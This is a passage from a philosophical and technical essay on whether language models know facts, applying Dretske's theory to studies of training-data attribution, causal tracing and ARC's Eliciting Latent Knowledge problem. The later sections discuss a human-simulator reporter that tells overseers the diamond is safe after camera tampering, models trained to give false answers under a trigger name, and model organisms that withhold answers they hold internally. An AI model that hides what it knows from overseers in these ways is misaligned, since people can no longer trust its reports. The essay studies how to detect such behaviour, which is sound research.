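Much of the earlier research compared how often a fact appears in the training text with how often finished models get it right. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the training text itself. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published the training text and many intermediate versions. They found facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, that a model began to get right early in training and kept getting right. They then went back to a version from before the model got the fact right, replaced some documents in the next stretch of text with unrelated ones, and repeated the training.

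Replacing every document that mentioned both Paris and France, and doing the same for the other facts, lowered the model's accuracy on these facts. But its accuracy stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. When every document that mentioned either one was replaced, the model did not learn the facts. Its accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the loss was specific to these facts. When documents that mentioned both came earlier in training, the model learned many of the facts sooner.

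These documents therefore helped cause the right answers, but it is less clear which statements in them mattered. The more drastic experiment replaced 17 to 44 per cent of all the documents in that stretch, and a document can mention Paris and France without stating which city is the capital. The model had also trained on earlier text that the researchers did not change.

The repeated runs also bear on safety theories of knowledge. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from runs with the same starting weights and the same texts in the same order. They attribute the differences to noise from spreading the work across many processors. If other training runs count as nearby possibilities, these runs are about as near as any could be.

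Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed facts from all of the training data. They first trained a small network on English Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as where a person was born, with an average of about 32 possible answers each. A fact counted as learned only if the network chose correctly in all three wordings of the question. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, along with sentences that mentioned only one half unless that half was very common, and trained a second network on the rest. On 3,221 facts that the full text covered well, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

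The averages understate how much the two networks differ in which facts they learned. The second network failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first had learned, or about 40 per cent. It must also have got about 160 facts right that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about one fact can help with another. For example, a network that has lost "Warsaw" is less likely to choose it over "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. They trained only one network of each kind, so some of the gains and losses may also be due to chance.

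Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, included a control for the effect of removing text as such. They took a network trained on English, continued its training on Persian text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts with five possible answers each. It got 46.6 per cent right. When they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the person or thing in question, it got 32.4 per cent right. Removing a similar amount of other text left the score at 47.2 per cent, so the loss came from what the missing sentences contained. (A network with no Persian training scored 26 per cent. Part of the remaining difference probably came from facts learned in English.)

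To keep the names familiar, they also made another version of the Persian text, replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained the name but none of the facts. Accuracy was even lower, at 28 per cent. The network therefore needed more than familiar names, although the repetitive replacement sentences may themselves have lowered accuracy.

Removing only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy to 40 per cent. Presumably the network could still learn from neighbouring sentences, as when one sentence names Einstein and the next says he died in Princeton. This may also help explain why so many facts survived in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment.

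Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, got a starker result without retraining any models. They took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google and searched for the answers in the 97 million documents used to train nanochat, a family of small models. They found answers to 66 per cent of the questions. A model with 1.9 billion weights answered 19.6 per cent of those questions correctly from memory, compared with 0.8 per cent of the rest. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in five or fewer.

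The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty as well as coverage. Still, with a score of 0.8 per cent, shortcuts can have produced very few right answers. Most of these questions, such as who sang "I Ran All the Way Home", probably offered no clue like a Finnish surname.

Together, the experiments make it likely that models recall many facts as in case A, where the answer depends on accounts of the person. But the experiments measure accuracy over hundreds of facts. To find out whether a particular answer is such a case, researchers have to connect it to particular documents.

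### Tracing one answer to its documents

The direct method would be to train the network again without a document and see how the answer changes. Doing this for each of several million documents would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained network:

influence of document z on answer q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the network's error in predicting a text, and ∇L describes how that error changes when each weight changes slightly. H describes how the average error over the training text curves as the weights change. A document gets a high score if adjusting the weights to predict it better also makes the answer more probable. The formula assumes that training ended with the error at a minimum, which is rarely true of language models. Researchers can also only approximate H for a large network.

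In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million documents for their influence on answers to 40 factual questions. The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. The influential documents mostly differed from question to question. For arithmetic and algebra, the influential documents almost never contained the answer, but many showed how to do similar calculations.

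These percentages do not show how many right answers came from documents that state them. The models answered half of the factual questions wrongly, and the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so documents outside the sample may have contained the answers not found in it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million training passages of a model with 8 billion weights for those that most influenced it on each of 5,415 facts. For 51.5 per cent of the facts, at least one of the ten most influential passages stated the fact. An ordinary keyword search found a passage stating the fact for 84.5 per cent.

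But the passages that state a fact are not always the ones that most affect the model's answer. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Passages chosen by the influence method raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average, and passages from the keyword search raised it by 0.83.

One example from Chang and colleagues is a real instance of case B. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model was guessing from the name. In another example, the question was about a man's native language, and the most influential passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. "Dutch" is a reasonable inference from that, but some equivocation remains because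 not everyone born in Amsterdam grows up speaking Dutch.

In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, 66 per cent of the ten sentences estimated to be most influential for each fact mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. These figures cover only facts that the network failed to learn when it was retrained without the removed sentences, which indicates that those sentences mattered. Either the estimates missed many of the important sentences, or sentences that mention Paris without France help a network to answer that Paris is the capital of France.

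A low score doesn't prove that a document had no effect. If the network learned a fact early in training from a hundred pages, one more page would change almost nothing at the end, and removing one of the hundred might also make little difference, even though the hundred pages together caused the answer.

Later researchers have tried to make the comparison with keyword search fairer. A search for "Paris" and "France" easily finds a sentence containing both words, whether or not the model learned anything from it. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that influence methods outperformed keyword search once its experiment consistently corrupted the answers to break this overlap in wording. *DataDignity* (2026) describes models trained on an invented encyclopedia and a test that includes decoys, which are documents on the same topic that lack the crucial fact. A method therefore has to find the document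 that supports the answer, not just a similar document.

Chang and colleagues also found that the influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had been trained for longer. Results from small networks may therefore underestimate how much today's models depend on texts that state the answer.

### People who never existed

Real biographies make it hard to rule out shortcuts, because names, birthplaces and languages are correlated. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this by inventing 100,000 people. For each one, a program picked a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject and an employer at random. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996. Her name gives no clue to these facts, so a network can answer questions about her only if it has learned from her biography.

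The set-up resembles Dretske's example of an office where employees draw lots and send their employer a memo. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so picking one at random generates about 16 bits of information. The biography carries all of this information, and the experimenter can check how much of it reaches the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on the biographies, gave them further training on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. In typical results from a follow-up paper with the same main title, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), the network got 9.7 per cent of the answers right when each person had one biography, and 96.6 per cent when each had five that varied in wording and sentence order.

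The networks trained on only one wording of each biography had memorised the text and could reproduce it, but they could not answer questions about it. Rewording a biography adds no information about the person, but in this experiment it largely determined whether the information affected the networks' answers.

Probes of the network's activations suggested a reason. When the network had trained on varied biographies, its activations at a person's name contained the facts about that person. When it had trained on only one biography per person, the facts were spread over the activations at the biography's other words, and most of those words are absent from a short question. On Dretske's theory, a network may therefore contain the information that a composer spoke Finnish and still not know it, because the information does not cause its answer.

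A single page about the composer could still be enough for a model to answer correctly. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network on varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, and a single biography of each of the others. Including the celebrities made the network much better at answering questions about the others. Mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training also helped. With one biography per person, the network then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about people who were not covered by its training questions.

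A model could still get a few answers right by chance or inference. A person's place of work depended on where their employer had its headquarters, and many of the companies were in New York, so always answering "New York" would often have been right. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same design and stresses that no fact should be derivable from another, so that the test measures recall rather than reasoning.

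These experiments give the clearest evidence that what a text states can cause a right answer. They don't show how often this happens in a model trained on the web. Recall is the only method that works when attributes are random, whereas a shortcut often works for real names and places. The biographies also contained no mistakes. Since the people don't exist, the network learned about the attributes the program assigned, not about anyone's life. If a real Anya Briar Forger happened to be born in Princeton, the network's answer about her would be an example of case C.

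### Telling recall from a shortcut

Questions about invented people can also expose shortcuts. If a model confidently says that a made-up person called Kye Ji-Su is a South Korean citizen, it cannot be recalling anything about him. Saynova and colleagues used made-up people to collect shortcut answers from GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. As examples of recall, they chose correct answers about well-known real subjects where they had found no shortcut. They counted a model's preference for an answer as a guess if it did not persist when they reworded the question.

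They then used causal tracing to compare what happened inside the networks. In this method, researchers first run the network normally. They then run it again with the name garbled, which makes the original answer less probable, and put back one internal state at a time from the first run. If putting back a state restores much of the lost probability, the answer depends on that state.

For recalled answers in GPT-2 XL, states in the middle layers at the end of the name had the largest effect on the answer. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for shortcuts no single place stood out. Saynova and colleagues also cut the connections through which later stages use the name. This lowered the probability of the answer by about 80 per cent for recall and 40 per cent for guesses, but hardly at all for shortcuts.

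Recall depended more on the name than shortcuts did. Recall needs the name to identify the person, whereas some of the shortcuts in this set ignore it, such as answering "London" because that word often follows "was born in". So the result doesn't show that a network can guess from a surname without using it.

When Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, shortcuts and guesses in equal parts, causal tracing gave much the same pattern as it did for recall alone, even though two thirds of the answers in the mixture did not fit that pattern. Earlier studies had checked only whether answers were correct, and had taken this pattern to be how networks produce facts in general.

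The measurements can also help classify a single answer. Saynova and colleagues trained a small network to sort answers into recall, shortcut, guess and ordinary continuation of a text. The network was right 72 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Its classification is useful evidence of whether an answer belongs to case A or case B, but would often be wrong. The researchers also say their filters missed some shortcuts, so a few answers they labelled as recall were probably something else.

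Well-designed multiple-choice questions can help researchers separate recall from a shortcut without looking inside the network. Oji and colleagues gave each question two sets of wrong answers, one random and one of close alternatives, which might be other Iranian cities if the question was about an Iranian's birthplace. They removed every mention of certain Persian subjects from the Persian text, then looked at facts about those subjects that the network answered correctly in English. In Persian, it got 55.2 per cent of them right with random alternatives but only 25 per cent with close ones, where chance is 20 per cent. The second figure rests on only about 24 facts, but it is consistent with a network that could infer from the name that the person was Iranian and had little other information about them.

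A similar test for the composer would offer other languages that are plausible for someone with her surname. "Finnish or Swedish?" is a better question than "Finnish, Spanish or Japanese?", which a model could answer from the name alone. To detect whether a model is inferring language from surnames, a researcher also has to ask about people whose language differs from the one their surname suggests.

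Fierro and colleagues describe another way to filter out guesses, by removing an essential part of the question. If a model still gives the right answer, it did not need the whole question. They suggest that methods for separating recall from guessing, and for tracing answers to training documents, could help decide whether a model's belief comes from something like intellectual virtue. On Dretske's theory, the same evidence has a simpler use because it bears directly on what caused the answer.

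### Replacing a state inside the network

Causal tracing shows which of the network's activations an answer depends on, but it involves garbling a name, which removes everything the name contributes. A more exact experiment would change one fact and leave the others alone.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and its activations included features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned Dallas, so the change in the answer came from the replaced features.

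This is good evidence that the model worked out the answer in two steps and did not just associate "Dallas" with "Austin". It also fits Dretske's requirement that a belief help control what a system does. But it doesn't show how the model came to connect Dallas with Texas. If every map and article had wrongly placed Dallas in California, a model trained on them might have had California features in the same position, and replacing them with Texas features would have worked just as well.

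The same limit applies to the composer example. Suppose researchers find the state that makes a model answer "Finnish", replace it with one for "Swedish", and the model then answers "Swedish". They would get this result in both case A and case C, because the two networks could have identical weights. Goldstein and Levinstein treat carrying information and causing behaviour as separate conditions on a mental representation. Intervening on activations tests whether a state causes behaviour, and a network could pass this test with a state that carries no information.

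Document tracing, by contrast, connects an answer to the text from which the network learned, but an influence score doesn't show what the network did with that text. The passage about the Californian professor affected an answer about Alemayehu Shumye even though it contained no information about him. An accurate account of the composer could raise the probability of "Finnish" just by giving the network one more example of a Finnish surname next to that word.

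A researcher could close much of this gap by combining the methods. They could train two copies of the same partly trained network, one on accounts that say "Finnish" and the other on accounts that say "Swedish". They could then ask both copies about the composer and move the activations at her name from one copy to the other. If the receiving copy then gave the other copy's answer, the statement in the accounts had produced a state that produced the answer. To rule out a general effect on surnames, they would also need to ask about other people with similar names, and the answers about them should stay the same.

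Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies would suit such an experiment, because the experimenter controls every source and the probes indicate where to look. An experiment on real people would also require historical research into who wrote the accounts and how they knew, which measurements of the network can't replace.

### When a document and a surname agree

In case D, the prompt contains an accurate document that gives the composer's mother tongue as Finnish, but the model would have said "Finnish" anyway because of her surname. An obvious test is to remove the document, and *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes such a test for any piece of text supplied with a question. The researchers remove the text, leave everything else in place, and sample several new answers. If the model tends to give the same answer without the text, they count it as having no influence.

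By this measure, the document in case D has no influence. The same paper points out that the measure captures what the answer depends on, not what the model relied on internally. Dretske's theory is about the actual cause, as in the case of the gullible man and the elephants. Removing the document can therefore show that it made a difference, but an unchanged answer doesn't show that the document played no part in causing the original one.

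Changing the document is more informative. If the document said "Swedish" and the model answered "Swedish", the document's content would control the answer, at least when it conflicts with the surname. Xu and colleagues used misleading prompts to show that supplied text can control answers in this way.

An answer that changed with the document would be sensitive, but it might still fall slightly short of Dretske's condition. A network might take its answer from the surname and let the document affect it only when the two disagree. The answer "Finnish" would then come from the surname, and the document would have had no effect on it. A document that didn't mention her language would also have left the belief in place, which counts against saying that the actual document sustained it, even though a different document would have removed it.

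Two further experiments would help. The first removes the clue by replacing the surname with a neutral one in both the document and the question. If the model still answers "Finnish", the document is enough by itself. The second leaves the text alone and cuts the connections between the word "Finnish" in the document and the place where the answer forms. If this lowers the probability of "Finnish" from 99 to 70 per cent, for example, the document was contributing, even though "Finnish" would still have been the most probable answer without it. This result would make the question of whether the document's contribution is enough for Dretske more definite, but would not settle it.

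The effect of cutting the connections to the surname would be harder to interpret, because the surname both suggests a language and identifies the person the document is about. A fall in probability could come from losing either piece of information.

Gu and colleagues' results suggest that models often combine supplied and stored information. When the 1.9-billion-weight model was given a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on questions covered by its training text rose from 19.6 to 46.8 per cent. The passages must have caused many of the additional right answers, since the model had failed to give them from memory. But even with a passage, the models did better on questions whose answers had appeared in training, and better still when those answers had appeared often. Adding irrelevant passages lowered accuracy.

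It is easiest to tell where a right answer came from when the model can hardly ever answer the question alone. Nanochat got fewer than one in a hundred questions right when the answer was missing from its training text, so if it answers such a question correctly after being given a document, the answer almost certainly came from the document. Case D is difficult only because the surname is such a good clue to the answer.

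To test the answer about the composer, a developer could give the model accurate documents about many people who break the name rule, mixed with documents about people who fit it, and ask for each person's mother tongue. The developer doesn't have to falsify anything, because accurate documents already differ in the same way as the facts. A model that answers "Finnish" for everyone is using the surname rather than the documents in its prompt.

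## Whether a model knows what it does not say

Asking what caused an answer only makes sense if the model gave one. Many researchers think that models also know things they never output. People who work on AI safety want to find out whether this is true, because if a system can work out that a plan will end badly and its users can't, they would like the system to warn those users.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation.

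### A diamond and a camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's view of the room and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A second model learns how people rate such videos, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video should get the highest rating.

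But a video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some series of actions too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. More cameras would help, though a capable enough planner might fool those too.

The predictor, however, seems to know what will happen. It must account for the tampering to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

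The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One is a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into the terms people use. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and picks the phrase that fits.

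The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and answers with that. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. When the camera shows a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people make predictable mistakes when labelling the training cases, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it repeats those mistakes.

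### What ARC means by "know"

The problem depends on the claim that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge, and they do not expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They defend this by arguing that every training method so far fails in imagined cases where hardly anyone would doubt that the model knew better. If researchers ever have to argue about whether a model really knew, they will already have made a lot of progress.

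They list some features that together strongly suggest knowledge, without calling any of them necessary. The question is about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand, and the model understands how people use the words. The most interesting features are causal. Something in the network's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation is the reason the network does well at its original task. The correlation also helps the network on the particular occasion.

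This is fairly close to Dretske's account, which also requires that whatever carries the information cause the relevant effect. But Christiano and colleagues require only a robust correlation, which is weaker than Dretske's probability of 1. Dretske requires the information to cause a belief, while they require the correlated feature to improve the network's performance, which in the vault example means predicting videos.

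One of their examples depends entirely on causal history. Someone asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". The normal explanation is that he knows the answer and is inclined to be honest. But suppose part of Bob's brain has been hollowed out, and a tiny machine computes the answer and makes his neurons produce the word. They think it would then be plainly wrong to explain his answer by saying he learned it in school. If someone instead asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", "it was random" is an acceptable explanation even if tiny machines influenced the choice, because people have no more detailed explanation in mind.

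The example is about what a reporter should tell people and does not define knowledge, but its machine resembles the device in Truetemp's head and Plantinga's neurological instrument. The example may also conflict with Dretske's account. If the machine's output depends on which city is the capital, and Bob believes what he finds himself saying, Dretske's bare definition seems to count him as knowing it. Anyone who denies this has to exclude deviant causes, as Jäger did.

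More generally, the reporter should distinguish the ordinary history behind a picture from others that would produce the same picture. The camera might be pointing at a screen, or the happy people in front of it might be actors. In Dretske's terms, the question is whether the channel conditions hold. A guard who watches the video while everything works can know that the diamond is there. But like the zoo visitor who cannot rule out a painted mule, the guard can't tell from the picture that nobody has faked it. A good reporter would give the guard that information through another channel.

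### Seeing 28 people

On Dretske's theory, whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone depends on whether it believes that the diamond is gone. A system can contain information without believing it. Dretske imagines someone who glances around a room and sees all 28 people in it. The person's visual experience contains the information that there are 28 people, but the person hasn't counted them, and so doesn't believe or know that there are 28.

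In *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske 1981), an excerpt from his book, he explains this as a difference in coding. A signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the same thing, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. (Engineers use these words for a different contrast, between continuous and discrete signals.)

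Dretske illustrates the step from one form to the other with a device for learner drivers. A speedometer registers a car's speed as one of 100 equally likely values, from 0 to 99 miles an hour, so it carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. It is connected to a converter with four tones, one for each gear. The third tone sounds from 25 to 49 miles an hour, a quarter of the possibilities, so it carries only log₂ 4 = 2 bits. By discarding the other 4.6 bits, the converter classifies 32 and 43 miles an hour as the same kind of thing.

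Dretske thinks all recognition requires losing information in this way, and that a system capable of knowledge must also be able to learn new ways of discarding information, which this device can't do. A child with sharp eyes may get more information from a bed of daffodils than her short-sighted teacher does. But only the teacher knows that they are daffodils, because the child has not yet learned to pick that information out of the rest.

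The predictor may be in the child's position. Its record of what is at each point in space carries the information that the diamond has left the vault, but only as part of a mass of detail. If no state of the predictor responds in the same way to all the arrangements in which the diamond is gone, the predictor does not believe, and so does not know, that the diamond is gone. The direct translator would then be the first to form that belief. The reporter would be just as useful to the guard, but it would be wrong to accuse the predictor of hiding what it knew.

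A real predictor might well develop a state for the diamond's absence, because the absence affects what many later videos show. It is less likely to develop states for ideas that only people use. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and a model that understands viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the model to answer that miasma was present, unless somebody poisoned the guests. A model could learn to give these answers without believing in miasma.

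### Present, readable, used and believed

People who say that a model has latent knowledge of a fact may mean that the information is present in the network, that a probe can read it, that the network uses it, or that the network believes it.

In Dretske's sense, a network has the information that a claim is true if, given its activations, there is no chance that the claim is false. This is a weak condition, which even a photograph of the 28 people meets.

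Information is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations. A probe's success may reflect its own abilities more than the network's. If the activations contain two numbers from the question, a powerful probe could multiply them even if the network never did. Researchers therefore often use only linear probes, which compute little more than a weighted sum, but these may miss information stored in a more complicated form. Even a successful probe, like the one that read the Othello board, may have found only a correlation and not information in Dretske's sense.

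A network uses information if that information affects what the network does. The learner driver's device uses the car's exact speed to choose a tone, although none of its tones stands for 43 miles an hour. The philosopher Harding argues that a network must use information in order to represent it, and defines use relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying use to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less able to explain what a system does. For latent knowledge, though, naming the task seems helpful, because the predictor is supposed to use the information about the camera to predict videos even if the reporter never uses it to answer questions.

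For belief, Dretske requires a state that acquired the role of carrying such information through learning and that helps to control behaviour.

ARC's criteria for latent knowledge require that a model use the information and that something like presence hold, though a robust correlation is enough and the probability need not be 1. They do not require that a probe can read the information. A model could have latent knowledge that no existing method could find, although that would make the problem worse. The criteria also do not mention belief, so a predictor could meet them and know nothing in Dretske's sense.

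A process reliabilist would normally count a state that usually matches the facts as knowledge only if it is also a belief. Radford held that Albert knew the date of the queen's death without believing it. Those who agree could drop the belief requirement, and latent knowledge might then be common.

On a safety theory of knowledge, it matters whether we judge the internal state or the answer. A model's internal state might match the truth in every nearby situation while its answer changes with the user's opinion, so only the state would be safe. Sensitivity would require the state to have been different if nobody had tampered with the camera.

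### Can a human simulator's answers be knowledge?

A human simulator's answers can sometimes meet Dretske's condition, even though it seems a clear example of a reporter that does not tell people what the system knows. Suppose the camera works and the diamond is in its place. The video shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and the simulator answers "yes" because a person who saw the video would think it was there. By the xerox principle, the information can pass from the video to the answer through the simulated person, just as it can pass from an event to a reader through a witness.

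(The video is only a prediction, and a future fact cannot cause a present answer. Dretske can allow for this, because the answer and the future fact may both depend on the present state of the vault, as a falling barometer and a storm both depend on air pressure. But a probability of 1 is a lot to ask of a prediction.)

Whether the answer is knowledge then depends on whether tampering is a relevant alternative. If the system only considers simple plans that could not fool the camera, a working camera can count as a channel condition. But if the system searches a huge number of plans for the one with the best-looking video, it may well find one that involves tampering. A picture of a diamond then doesn't settle whether the diamond is there, just as seeing Jimmy doesn't settle that it is Jimmy if it could be his twin. The simulator's "yes" would not be knowledge even when it was true.

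Safety gives the same result, since the system could easily have chosen a plan that involved tampering. Sensitivity may be easier to satisfy. In the most similar situation where the diamond is missing, a clumsy thief might have taken it in full view of the camera, and the simulator would then have answered "no". The simulator might be right 999 times in 1,000 when a weak system chooses the plans and far less often when a strong one does, so a process reliabilist's verdict depends on which of these counts as the process.

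If someone has tampered with the camera and the diamond is gone, the simulator's "yes" is false, so it cannot be knowledge on any theory. The system may still contain the information that the diamond is gone, and may have used it to predict the video, but that information does not produce the simulator's answer.

A direct translator can fail Dretske's condition. It reports whatever the predictor represents, so if the predictor is right about the diamond by luck, the translator is too. ARC's distinction is about which part of the system an answer comes from, while Dretske's condition is about whether the answer depends on the fact, so settling one question does not settle the other.

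### Probes for truth

Economists can get people to reveal their beliefs by paying them. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a scheme in which someone states a probability x for an event and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A person who thinks the event 70 per cent likely expects to earn the most by stating 0.7. This won't work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can see and change every activation in a network, which they can't do with a brain, so they have looked in the activations for a signal that marks statements as true or false.

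In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method for finding such a signal largely without labels showing which answers are right. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Researchers run the network on many pairs of inputs, each a statement and its negation. They search for a probe whose probabilities for the two sum to about 1, and penalise probes that always output 0.5.

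Other things besides truth fit this description. If most people believe a statement, they disbelieve its negation, so a signal for popular opinion would pass the same test, as would a signal for what a human simulator would answer. The method also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers check the probe against some known answers. Fabien Roger found that, with this step alone, even some probes with random weights could score well. Herrmann and Levinstein found that other truth probes failed on negated sentences. Together, these results suggest that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what it detects.

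### Models trained to answer falsely

A stricter test uses models whose answers and internal states should disagree. Mallen and colleagues gave eight open models extra training separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which produced 96 models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it contained "Bob". For addition, the false rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

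They then trained probes on Alice's questions alone and tested them on Bob's, where the model's own answers followed the false rule. The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference in accuracy between an untruthful and a truthful model. It recovered 75 per cent when they trained it on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. Burns's method recovered 54 per cent in this harder test, and only 15 per cent when they applied it to all the questions together.

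The right answers were often readable while the model gave wrong ones, but whether the model used them probably varied with the type of question. To tell whether the first digit of a sum is one too high, a network presumably has to work out the correct sum, so it needs the right answer even when it answers as Bob. Other questions were about whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and Bob's rule was just to look for words such as "not" and "never". The network could follow that rule without working out the right answer. Yet in the harder test the best probe recovered slightly more of the gap on these questions (86 per cent) than on addition (81 per cent), so a fact can apparently be just as readable when the model doesn't need it to answer.

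These results fit a safety theorist's distinction between the state and the answer, since changing the name changed the answers much more than it changed the probes' readings. But Alice's answers were always right in training, so a probe could have picked up "what Alice would answer" instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues' experiment was not designed to separate these. Separating them would have required an Alice who was sometimes wrong, like the people in ARC's problem with human simulators.

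*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent test models that withhold correct answers even though their hidden reasoning still contains them.

### Right answers that never come out

A model's answers can fall short of what a probe can read even if nobody trained the model to answer falsely. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden factual knowledge in three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product, and had it answer each one 1,000 times. If the model never gave the right answer from their data, they added it to the list of answers.

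They measured knowledge by how well a score ranked the answers on this list:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

If K is 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of responding "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than any external one.

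The probe's K was higher than that of the best external score for all three models, by 40 per cent on average, 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and only 14 per cent for Meta's Llama. One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It never produced the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first.

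For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 per cent when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent. This is too often to be luck if the lists were long, because a random ranking of one right answer and 50 wrong ones would put the right one first only once in 51 times.

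The probe was much less useful for improving the models' answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have been 32 per cent if the right answer had been added wherever the samples lacked it, but a user would have to know the right answer already to add it.

Gekhman and colleagues compare this with having a word on the tip of one's tongue. That may be too generous, because the probe reads the network's activations after the network has processed the question together with a proposed answer. It shows that something in the network favours "Volvo Buses" once those words are supplied, much as a student may recognise the right option in a multiple-choice test without being able to recall it. A probe can also rank answers perfectly while every score leaves a good deal of doubt. Its score for "Volvo Buses" was only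 0.465, slightly less than an even chance of being right.

A high rank could also come from a shortcut. The researchers chose types of question whose answers are hard to guess, but this question contains the word "Volvo". A probe that ranked a Finnish name above a list of Spanish ones as the spouse of someone from Helsinki would be much like the model in case B. To count the ranking as knowledge in Dretske's sense, one would have to show that the training text produced it by carrying the fact, which Gekhman and colleagues did not set out to do. They also used only one wording of each question and did not test whether the models knew related facts.

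For most of these answers, it is unclear whether the model uses any of the information the probe reads. Asking the model whether a proposed answer was true always ranked answers better than using its probability of producing them. So models can use some of the information to check an answer even if they don't use it to produce one, which supports defining use relative to a task.

### Pushing a model towards the answer

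Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, try to separate latent knowledge from mere correlation by intervening. They look for directions in a network's activations that might represent the right answer, push the activations slightly along each direction and then slightly the opposite way, and compare the results:

causal knowledge score = (P₊ − P₋) / 2ε,

where ε is the size of the push, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives the right answer after each push. If the score is above 0.15, they take the direction to represent real knowledge. They then push harder along the directions that pass, so that the model gives the answer openly.

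This tests whether a direction can affect the answer, which a probe alone does not. But calculating the score requires knowing the right answer, and in ARC's problem nobody outside the model knows it. Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent (the six figures in their main table average 83.4). As they describe the procedure, it uses the right answer to choose the directions, pushes the model along them, and counts a success if the model gives that answer, so a model might pass without having known it beforehand.

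Even if the right answer came from somewhere else, the score would show only that a state can produce an answer, not whether the state depended on the fact. The experiment that replaced Texas features with California ones has the same limit.

### What feedback on answers cannot settle

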